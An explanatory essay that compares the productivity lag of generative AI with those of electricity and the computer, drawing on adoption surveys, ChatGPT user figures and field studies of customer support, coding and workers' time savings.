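# Does the rapid adoption of generative AI show that its economic effects will arrive sooner than those of electricity and the computer?

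## Why did earlier general-purpose technologies take decades to pay off, and what would fast adoption change?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images, audio or video in response to a request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Many economists put generative AI in the same class as electricity and the computer, which raised labour productivity (output per hour worked) across whole economies, but only long after they went on sale. People have adopted generative AI much faster than they adopted either of those, so some economists expect its effects to arrive sooner. Whether they are right depends a good deal on why the earlier delays were so long.

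Economists usually define a general-purpose technology as one that spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed this definition in the 1990s, with electric motors as one of their examples. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote their point that motors not only cut energy bills but also let engineers design better factories. The definition is loose, though. David and Wright already feared that the concept "may be getting out of hand", and a list that Richard Lipsey and two colleagues drew up in 2005 runs from the domestication of plants to the internet.

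### The light bulb and the dynamo

Whether a technology is general-purpose affects how long it speeds up productivity growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two electrical inventions. The light bulb made workplaces brighter and safer, and productivity grew faster while firms were installing it. Once nearly every workplace had bulbs, growth fell back to its old rate, though output per hour stayed higher than before. The dynamo, which turns mechanical motion into electric current, raised growth for longer because it led to further inventions. Factories first saved energy by replacing belts with wires, then found better ways to arrange their machines, while electrical equipment kept improving. Each follow-on invention raised growth temporarily, as the light bulb had, and these periods of faster growth overlapped.

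Fast adoption brings forward all the gains from a light bulb but only the first round of gains from a dynamo, because the later rounds depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. Suppose an invention can raise output per hour by a one-time 3%. If firms take ten years to adopt it, it adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If they take three years, it adds a full point a year, but only for those three years.

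Forecasters disagree on whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, with a productivity boost that fades once adoption saturates, or the dynamo, with a more sustained one. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) is closer to the light bulb. It projects a boost to annual growth that peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and eventually falls to 0.04 points, which comes from shifts between sectors. Baily, Byrne and colleagues lean towards the dynamo, though a little less firmly than before. Their 2025 draft found "substantial evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, but the version published in spring 2026, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, called the evidence "suggestive".

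### Electricity in the factory

The standard account of the electrical delay comes from the economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* compared electricity with the computer at a time when the computer's benefits seemed to be missing. David revisited the figures in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical horsepower in US manufacturing. Electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery was roughly 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. David and Wright put it at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

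The first electric motors were driving factory machinery within about two years of Edison's stations, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, so availability alone cannot explain the delay. Cheap power came later, with regional utilities' rates falling substantially only after 1914–17, but David and Wright blame the slow pace mostly on the factories that owners already had. A steam-driven plant sent power from a central engine to its machines through heavy overhead shafts and belts, and it did not pay to scrap a plant that still worked for an electric one.

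Many owners therefore compromised by adding electric motors to the equipment they had, with each motor turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" left the layout of the factory much as it was. The larger change was "unit drive", a separate motor on each machine. Walls no longer had to hold up overhead shafts, so firms could build light, single-storey factories. They could set out machines in the order of the work, which reduced the carrying of materials back and forth, and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, judged the energy savings less important than the extra output that firms got from the same capital and labour.

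The payoff came in the 1920s, when good conditions for investment gave firms a reason to build new plants. By David and Wright's figures, labour productivity growth in manufacturing rose from a trend rate of 1.5% a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth in total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and other inputs combined, also sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David found that the productivity surge was closely associated with the spread of motors on individual machines.

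Electricity was not the only cause, however. Mass immigration from Europe ended in these same years, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that two largely independent changes coincided in the 1920s, one in electric power and one in the labour market. This is a reason to be wary of treating the roughly forty years between Edison's stations and the surge as a fixed delay for electricity, let alone for other technologies.

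### The computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists debated this puzzle for the next decade. David argued that computers had spread less than they appeared to. They provided only 0.56% of the services that US businesses drew from their stock of durable equipment in 1979, and 13.8% by 1990. Computers in the late 1980s were therefore at roughly the same stage as electric motors in factories at the start of the twentieth century.

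Labour productivity growth did eventually pick up. It was only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, according to the figures David used. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a US policy institute, puts it at nearly 3% a year in the boom of 1995–2004 and about half that in the 2010s.

The productivity lag here is the time from a technology's first mass-market product to a visible rise in national productivity. For the computer, it was about fourteen years counting from the IBM PC of August 1981, and around forty counting from the first business mainframes. "Decades" is therefore fair for the computer in general but slightly overstates the lag for the personal computer.

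Firms also repeated something like group drive with computers. David describes companies that bought personal computers and then used many of them as terminals for the mainframe they already owned. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Much of the additional cost went on support, upkeep and the time staff spent learning new software. Workers produced more documents, and better-looking ones, but the organisation of work changed little.

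### The argument from fast adoption

These histories combine three kinds of delay. A technology has to reach its users, the users then have to rely on it heavily, and firms have to reorganise work around it. Reorganising takes complementary investment, meaning spending on software, data, training and redesigned jobs. The time this investment takes is the organisational lag. The three stages overlap, as they did in factories that bought motors years before they bought new buildings.

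The stages should also be measured differently. An adoption rate is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, while intensity of use is how much they use it. David's percentages for electricity are closer to intensity, because they give the share of factory horsepower that was electric, not the share of factories that owned a motor. Comparing his 5% for 1899 with the share of adults who have tried ChatGPT would greatly overstate ChatGPT's progress relative to electricity's.

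With that in mind, the case for a short lag goes like this:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to raise national productivity.
2. Slow uptake caused much of that delay.
3. People have taken up generative AI far faster.
4. So its effects on productivity should come sooner.

The first claim rests on very few cases, though they are well documented. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which David's work supports. He gave two explanations for the computer puzzle. One was that slow diffusion can hold back productivity for many years, because a technology takes a long time to spread and become part of ordinary work. The other was that early gains often take the form of better quality, which official statistics miss. He also showed by algebra that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed 50% diffusion.

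A simple model shows why. If the old method costs 1, the new method is cheaper by a fraction *c*, and a share *s* of production uses the new method, then average cost is 1 − *cs* and productivity grows at the rate *c*(d*s*/d*t*)/(1 − *cs*). If *s* follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, it rises fastest at 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because the denominator shrinks as *s* rises. For a method that saves 30% of costs, the peak comes when about 54% of production has switched. US factories passed the halfway mark around 1919, just as their productivity took off.

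Spread is the only process in this model, so doubling its speed halves the lag. This is the argument from fast adoption in its simplest form. David would not have gone so far, because he thought close numerical parallels between the dynamo and the computer were more likely than not to be coincidence, and he warned against using them to predict timing.

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has studied computers and productivity since the 1980s, has drawn the inference most plainly. He told Fortune (2023) that general-purpose technologies often need a decade or more to produce significant gains, but that "this time it's definitely happening faster." He expected productivity growth to roughly double over the coming decade. In *Technology alone is never enough for true productivity*, a conversation with the consultancy McKinsey, he said of generative AI that "the lag is shorter".

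His reasons are more careful than the four-step version. He pointed to the power of the technology, how easily ordinary workers can start using it within hours, and the internet and cloud systems already in place to deliver it. He attributed ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in 60 days to those existing systems. He still expected some lag while firms rethink how they run. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) made an optimistic case in *Machines of mind* a few months after ChatGPT's release, and it also included firms investing in new skills and changing their business processes.

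By February 2026, Brynjolfsson was arguing in a newspaper column that the take-off had become visible. Fortune (2026) contrasted his view with that of Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who adapted Solow's remark about computers: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data."

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) supplies much of the evidence for the third step but does not endorse the fourth. It finds that Americans took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. It says the technology's economic impact "depends on the speed and intensity of adoption", which makes speed one condition among others, and it does not forecast the length of the lag. The lead over the personal computer also came from use at home. Uptake at work was about the same for both technologies, and national productivity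 statistics count what people produce at work.

### The rival reading

Many economists, sometimes including Brynjolfsson, instead emphasize that most of the delay came after adoption, while firms worked out how to use what they had bought. In a conversation with Paul Krugman, *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, Brynjolfsson said that general-purpose technologies rarely have a big effect right away, and that the gains usually come only after firms change their processes and retrain their staff. Syverson likewise says that companies cannot simply plug in AI and collect the benefits. Baily and colleagues are optimistic about how far generative AI could raise productivity, but they warned in 2025 that bringing revolutionary technologies into the economy has historically been "a protracted process".

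The evidence from electrification fits rather well with the idea that productivity gains depend on reorganising work as well as adopting the technology. Factories first installed electric motors that each drove a group of machines, which required little reorganisation. Productivity surged when they gave each machine its own motor and put up new buildings.

Economists had a similar dispute in the 1990s, when some commentators said that computers were spreading too fast for the history of the dynamo to be any guide. On a simple count, computers did spread faster. Electricity's share of factory power took 25 years to climb from about 0.5% to 38%, and by David's extrapolation computers made the same climb in their share of equipment services in 18. David replied that the comparison should be with the motors that drove individual machines, because those were the ones that had mattered for productivity.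 Their share of factory horsepower grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, almost the same rate as the computer's share from 1979 to 1997 (26.4%). More generally, he argued that the pace depends on how hard it is to change everything else around the technology. The commentators had some support, since the upturn followed the IBM PC sooner than the 1920s surge followed Edison's stations, but two cases cannot show that faster spread was the reason.

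Another problem with the claim that slow uptake caused the delay is that factory owners were slow to buy electric motors largely because they had to pay for a new factory to get the full benefit. Electricity's share of factory power rose as they rebuilt. An office worker can start using ChatGPT before their employer reorganises anything. This helps explain why generative AI could spread so quickly, but it also makes its spread a much weaker sign of how far reorganisation has progressed than electricity's was.

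## How fast has generative AI spread, and how much is it used?

### ChatGPT's user counts

ChatGPT gained its first million users within about five days of its release, Bove (2023) reported in Fortune. The better-known figure of 100 million users in two months is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, not a figure from OpenAI. They used data from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic (Hu, 2023). The estimate may be much too high. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Similarweb extrapolates from browser extensions. He put more trust in a press report of more than 30 million users, which cited two people with knowledge of the figures.

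The later figures are OpenAI's own, and most of them count weekly ChatGPT users. The total passed 100 million after a year, 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025 (문, 2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*). It reached 900 million in February 2026 (9to5Mac, *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*). At the end of July, OpenAI announced a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*), about seven months later than it had hoped. The latest count, from early December 2026, is more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

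These counts are weak evidence about work. Most weekly users pay nothing, and someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a large sample of consumer conversations. The share related to work fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, according to Gizmodo's report of their figures. Work use was still growing, but personal use grew faster. OpenAI's usage data exclude its coding tool, Codex, and the accounts that companies buy for their staff, so they probably understate business use, as OpenAI acknowledges. Surveys measure more directly how many people use generative AI at work.

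### The comparison with the computer and the internet

Bick and colleagues measure generative AI use in the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. They modelled it on the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of employment. In October 1984 the government added questions to its survey about whether people used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. Bick and colleagues copied the wording but replaced the computer with generative AI, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two technologies across forty years.

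Their respondents come from a commercial panel of people who answer online surveys for payment, and such people may be keener on new software than their neighbours. Weighting the sample by age, education and occupation cannot fully correct for that. However, the survey's figures for ChatGPT use agree closely with those from a Pew Research Center survey that samples addresses at random and includes people without internet access, as Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*

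The researchers measure the speed of adoption from each technology's first mass-market product, which was the IBM PC in August 1981 for the personal computer and ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. For the internet, they start from April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation retired its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic.

In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of respondents used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years. The PC had reached 20% after three years, the earliest point the researchers could measure. The gap was small at work, where 28% of workers used generative AI, compared with 25% who used computers in 1984.

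These first figures for generative AI were probably too low. Until 2025 the survey's first question was whether people had heard of generative AI, and only those who said yes were asked whether they used it. In August 2025 Bick and colleagues tested the effect of this order by randomly assigning respondents to answer either the awareness question or the use question first. Awareness was 79.6% in the old order and 88.4% when the use question came first. People who had heard of the technology were about equally likely to use it in both groups, so the old order had missed users as well as non-users. Some respondents may have guessed that saying no would spare them further questions. Awareness under the old order was almost the same in August 2024 (79.4%), so the researchers assumed that the earlier waves had the same bias and reweighted them, which raised reported use by 5 to 6 percentage points.

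The correction changed the finding about work. In their February 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues wrote that workers had adopted generative AI "as fast as" the PC. The version published in *Management Science* in 2026 has "faster than" instead. After the correction, the lead in late 2024 was only 6 to 8 percentage points, so most of it came from the reweighting. Later survey waves give the finding much stronger support. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 40.7% of workers used generative AI, compared with 25% who used computers slightly more than three years after the IBM PC's release.

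### Adoption since 2024

The corrected figures appear in two public data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Adoption Rate for Work*. The latest wave is from May 2026.

| Quarter | Any use (% of adults 18–64) | Use for work (% of employed adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6 | 33.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3 | 31.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0 | 32.7 |
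| Q2 2025 | 51.9 | 35.1 |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5 | 37.4 |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9 | 40.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9 | 43.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8 | 45.2 |

The dip at work in late 2024 may be sampling noise, and growth since then has been steady. Other surveys do not all agree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three surveys that ask about use at work. Gallup's also shows a continued rise, but one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows a recent fall. In late 2025, adoption was about 18% in the Census Bureau's survey of firms and 41% in Bick and colleagues' survey of workers, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

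The widely repeated claim that generative AI reached "53% population adoption" within three years almost certainly refers to the United States. Product Impact Pod's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Just Dropped* attributes the number to Stanford University's annual AI report. Some people take it to mean 53% of the world, which would be more than four billion people. Yet ChatGPT had reached only about 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and OpenAI still reports only 1.2 billion weekly users. The US survey put adoption at 51.9% in the second quarter of 2025 and 54.5% in the third.

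### How quickly are US states evening out?

A national average can hide places that lag far behind. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, used its own records to estimate how quickly this gap was closing between US states. It gave each state an index, the state's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population, so a state with average use scores 1. The model then assumes that each state moves towards 1 at a steady rate:

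ln *A*ₜ = *β* ln *A*ₜ₋₁

Here *A*ₜ is the state's index in a given quarter, and *β* is the fraction of the gap (in logarithms) that remains after one quarter. Half the gap disappears after ln 0.5 / ln *β* quarters. Anthropic compared August with November 2025 and estimated *β* at about 0.77, a half-life of 2.65 quarters, or roughly eight months. Its benchmark for important twentieth-century technologies is 0.99, a half-life of about 17 years.

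The estimate of 0.77 is probably too low. Each index comes from a sample of conversations, so a state that scored too high by chance in August will tend to score lower in November, which looks like convergence even if use hasn't changed. Anthropic tried to remove this effect by predicting each state's August index from its mix of occupations. That raised *β* to between 0.86 and 0.89, for a half-life of 14 to 18 months. The headline estimate, that use could even out in 2 to 5 years, is roughly the time it takes to close 90% of the gap, with 2 years corresponding to a *β* of 0.77 and 5 years to 0.89.

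Even the corrected figures are uncertain. A value of 1 would mean no convergence. One figure differs from 1 only at the lenient 10% significance level, and the other does not differ even at that level. The data cover three months of conversations with one company's product, and about a third of those conversations involve software work. Anthropic found no sign of convergence between countries and warned that diffusion within the US might turn out slower.

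I would add a doubt about the benchmark.

The figure of around 50 years comes from research on how long hiring for technology-related jobs took to spread across the country. People can start using a chatbot long before any employer near them recruits for AI jobs, so the spread of chatbot use and the spread of hiring are not really comparable. Claude use could also even out across states while remaining very low in all of them.

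### Hours of use

The share of work hours that involve generative AI is much lower than the share of people who use it. Bick and colleagues ask workers how many days they used it in the past week, and roughly how long they used it on those days. In late 2024, about a third of those who used it for work did so every workday, and about a third used it for at least an hour on the days they used it. Because workers answer in bands, such as 15 to 59 minutes, the researchers estimate a wide range for the share of all US work hours that involved generative AI. Their 2024 paper gave 0.5 to 3.5%, and the 2026 version gives 1 to 7% for the same year.

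Their public tracker shows that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% in the second half of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* By then, workers also reported time savings equal to 2.2% of all work hours. Most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users, although The FRED Blog, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs, concludes that existing users are relying on the technology more heavily. Bick and colleagues find that average weekly hours among people who use it for work have been flat since November 2024. Simple division supports them, since assisted hours come to about 13% of the average work user's time at the start of the period and 14% at the end, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week.

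Bick and colleagues describe current adoption as "widespread but shallow". Since August 2025 they have shown each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they do and which they use generative AI for. More than 20% of workers use it for their job in four out of five occupations, but the share exceeds 70% in only one out of six. The rate is 81% among computer programmers and 8% among receptionists. Rates are lower for individual tasks. The highest is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and about three in five tasks are below 20%.

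Much of the variation in use is between people who do very similar work. Workers with more experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning to use it takes some initial effort and that later uses come more easily. If so, people should use it more as they gain experience, but hours per user have stayed flat so far.

The survey probably misses some use. People may not think of automatic writing suggestions as generative AI, so the researchers treat the survey's adoption rates as a lower bound. Hours are also an awkward measure of how much people use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. A worker who spends five minutes instructing an agent that then runs for three hours might report only the five minutes.

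Still, generative AI has spread quickly even when measured by share of work hours, which is a stricter measure than the adoption rate and allows a better comparison with electricity. Around two decades after Edison's first stations, electric motors supplied 5 to 11% of the power in US factories. Generative AI assists 6.3% of work hours three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. These shares are not fully comparable, because an electric motor did the whole job of driving a machine, while a chatbot may help only a little in an hour that counts as assisted.

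The share of work hours assisted by generative AI is also far below the 50% mark at which David expected the largest gains. It would take about 30 years to get there if it keeps rising by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or seven or eight years if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Eighteen months of data is too little to tell which projection is closer, and many jobs may never involve generative AI for half their hours.

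### Is the comparison with the PC fair?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that generative AI is spreading faster than the PC did, arguing that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each technology and how much more it cost to buy a PC than to open a chatbot. In his slides for the paper, Narayanan reports that 40% of adults use generative AI and that they use it in 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

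Generative AI has a clear lead over early computers in the number of users at work, but it may not lead in hours of use. The 1984 question asked whether people used a computer at work, not for how long. If 25% of workers used computers, and each spent a quarter of the working day (two hours) on them, computers were involved in about 6.3% of work hours, the same as generative AI in 2026. Many early users were secretaries and administrative staff, who could easily have spent longer than that at a keyboard, so computers may have been ahead in hours.

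Bick and colleagues suggest that generative AI spread faster than the PC and the internet partly because of cost. Computers required expensive hardware and the internet required a modem and a subscription, while ChatGPT has a free version. The faster spread is still real, and cheap access does remove one cause of delay. But a firm that bought PCs in 1984 had to expect enough benefit to justify the expense, whereas someone can try a free chatbot without expecting much, so each new user is weaker evidence of economic value.

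The starting dates are easier to defend. The 1984 question covered every kind of computer, including terminals connected to mainframes, which businesses had used since long before 1981. Counting only PCs would lower the 25%, and counting all computers would move the start date back by decades. Either change would increase generative AI's lead. An earlier start date for generative AI would reduce it. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 to developers in 2020, and three years after that is 2023, before the survey's first wave. However, GPT-3 was not a mass-market product, as ChatGPT and the IBM PC were.

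The help ChatGPT got from existing phones and internet connections is harder to adjust for. Other apps had the same help, so in this respect they are a closer match than the PC. Hu reports that TikTok reached 100 million users about nine months after its global launch and that Instagram took two and a half years. If the UBS estimate is right, ChatGPT was faster than both. If the insiders' figure of 30 million is closer, its lead over TikTok is uncertain, though it still passed 100 million weekly users within about a year. Much of ChatGPT's speed is therefore typical of a popular free app, and few people would expect TikTok's rapid spread to lead to a productivity boom.

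## Does generative AI raise productivity where it is used?

Rapid adoption can shorten the productivity lag only if people get more done with generative AI. In some jobs they clearly do, and soon after they start using it. Much less of the gain seems to carry through to finished products, and very little of the evidence covers the effect on national output.

### The customer support study

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions from American small-business owners in text chats that averaged 40 minutes. The company gave some of the agents an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which the supplier had trained further on customer chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents. During a chat, the assistant suggested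 replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed only 38%.

The rollout took place mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, two years before ChatGPT. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months. This let the researchers use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each agent's work after they got the assistant with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it.

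Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, an increase of 0.30 from about two. They finished chats faster and handled more of them at once, while customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed. Without adjusting for differences between individual agents, the estimated gain was higher, at 24%, partly because the agents who received the assistant were already more productive than those who never did.

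The gain varied a great deal with skill. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled fifth saw no significant gain in issues resolved, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that other agents learned the habits of the best agents through the assistant, while the best agents had little to learn from it. Agents seem to have retained some of what they learned. When the system broke down, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, although breakdowns were rare and the estimates are noisy.

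The timing of the gains matters most for the argument about the lag. Productivity rose in the first month, slightly more in the second, and then held steady until the end of the data. This company gave its agents three hours of training and left their jobs much as they were, whereas factory owners had needed new buildings to get the most from electric motors.

But the company already had much of what the assistant needed. Its agents worked entirely in text, it kept records of which chats had gone well, and it had a library of technical documents to link to. A firm whose knowledge is mostly unwritten would have to write it down first. Even at this company, a limited budget and a shortage of trainers held back the rollout, and only 1,636 of the agents in the data had access to the assistant.

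The study also covers one company, one kind of work and a model that is now very old. Later models might help skilled agents more, or handle many chats without an agent. Results differ even within customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, found that generative AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved problems, and disrupted the work of top performers.

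Across many occupations, productivity gains tend to be smaller where conditions are closer to ordinary work. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. Gains are generally lower still in natural experiments, where researchers study a rollout they did not design. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so they provide little evidence about work with unclear goals or work that depends on many other people.

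### From code to finished software

Software developers leave a dated record of each stage of their work, which helps researchers trace whether a gain on one task carries through to later stages. Early estimates were often small. *Who is using AI to code?*, a 2025 draft by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, estimated that a developer who used AI for 30% of their code made only 2.4% more commits (saved batches of code changes). Tools have improved greatly since then, and two studies from 2026 find much larger effects.

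He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it goes into the product. The company did not limit developers' use of AI coding tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

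AI probably did not cause all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of co-workers in the same months, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compared developers only with people who had not yet started using AI, gave 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is plausible, but the estimates still range from 14% to 46% at a company that was about as favourable to AI as any.

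The gain also took longer to build up than in customer support. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the estimated effect reached 51% after three months and roughly 100% after nine. Developers may have been learning, but the models were also improving over those months, and the data cannot separate the two. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The smaller gain in older code is a little like the trouble that owners of steam-driven factories had with electric motors, but newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

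The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI reviewed 84% by the end. Spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which is still small next to a developer's salary. These figures don't measure how much the extra code was worth to the company's customers.

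Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, get closer to an answer. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, since many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller on later stages of production:

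| Outcome | Level after adopting all these tools (before adoption = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a numbered version of a program that is ready to use, so it is the closest of these measures to final output. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people still have to do part of the work at each stage, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

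A simple example shows how tight that limit is. Suppose releases *Y* depend equally on code *X* and human effort *H*, with both starting at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, releases rise by 21% when AI doubles the code and by only 26% when it produces unlimited code. Releases can rise further only if people do their part of the work faster or AI takes it over.

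These percentages average each developer's own percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a full-time programmer. Agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active, which means that total output probably rose by less than the averages suggest. People also often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which could make its effect look larger. The researchers tested for this by applying the same method to tools that do not use AI, and found very small effects. Still, their results differ greatly from those of a 2025 randomised trial they cite, by Becker and colleagues, in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower.

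Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps in most of them but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find the good ones. The data leave out programs that companies write for their own use, and these can also save labour.

### What workers do with the time they save

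Most workers' output is harder to count than pull requests, so researchers ask them how much time they save. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the past week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, though about half saved little or nothing. Across all workers, including non-users, the average saving was 1.4%.

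The survey also asked people to rate their current output, taking their output before generative AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the benefit as an easier day. Official statistics would not show this gain, because someone who finishes early and rests at their desk records the same hours and output as before. If they went home instead, recorded hours would fall and labour productivity would rise.

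However, people can only guess at their output on such a scale, and errors in their guesses push a correlation towards zero even when a real link exists. The share of work time users spent resting rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which seems too little to account for most of a 3.8% saving. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and two in five of those blamed their own inexperience with the tools. If they are right, some of the missing output may appear as they learn.

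In a Danish survey, by contrast, 85% of chatbot users said they moved the time they saved to other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. The survey, reported in Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), covered about 25,000 people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are especially likely to affect, including software developers, teachers and office clerks.

Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. Roughly 8% of users had taken on such tasks where their employer did nothing to promote chatbots, and the share was about twice as high where employers did promote them. About 35% of the new tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Many teachers, for example, now spend time checking whether students used AI to write their homework. This work takes up time that chatbots save but adds little output.

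Because Denmark keeps monthly records of pay and hours, Humlum and Vestergaard could also check whether chatbot users' jobs had changed without relying on what the users reported. Users earned more than similar non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT was released. Afterwards, the two groups' earnings and hours changed by about the same amount. The researchers rule out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024, a more cautious limit than the 1% in the 2025 version of their paper. They found no detectable rise in earnings even among daily users or people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

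This is good evidence against a large early effect on pay, but weaker evidence about productivity. In the earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average time savings of 3%. If employers had passed half of a 3% productivity gain on to workers, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, an increase too small for the study to rule out. Employers might also keep the whole gain, at least for a while. The researchers had no company accounts from after 2022, so they could not check output or profits. The study's records also end before the coding agents behind the large increases in software became common.

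### From hours of use to national productivity

Multiplying the share of work hours in which people use generative AI by the productivity gain during those hours gives a rough estimate of the national effect. In their 2024 paper, Bick and colleagues used their estimate of 0.5 to 3.5% of hours and a gain of 25%, the median in five randomised studies, to calculate an increase in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875%. They warned that this calculation assumes the gains in small studies would hold across the economy.

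The same calculation with the 2026 figure of 6.3% of hours gives about 1.6%. With the 15% gain from customer support, it gives 0.9%.

Workers' reports of time saved provide another estimate of productivity gains. Bick and colleagues ask people who used generative AI for work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, and count non-users as saving nothing. The savings rose from 1.6% of all work hours in the second half of 2024 to 2.2% in early 2026, according to The FRED Blog. If workers turned all that time into output, the US would now produce about 2.2% more per hour than it would without generative AI.

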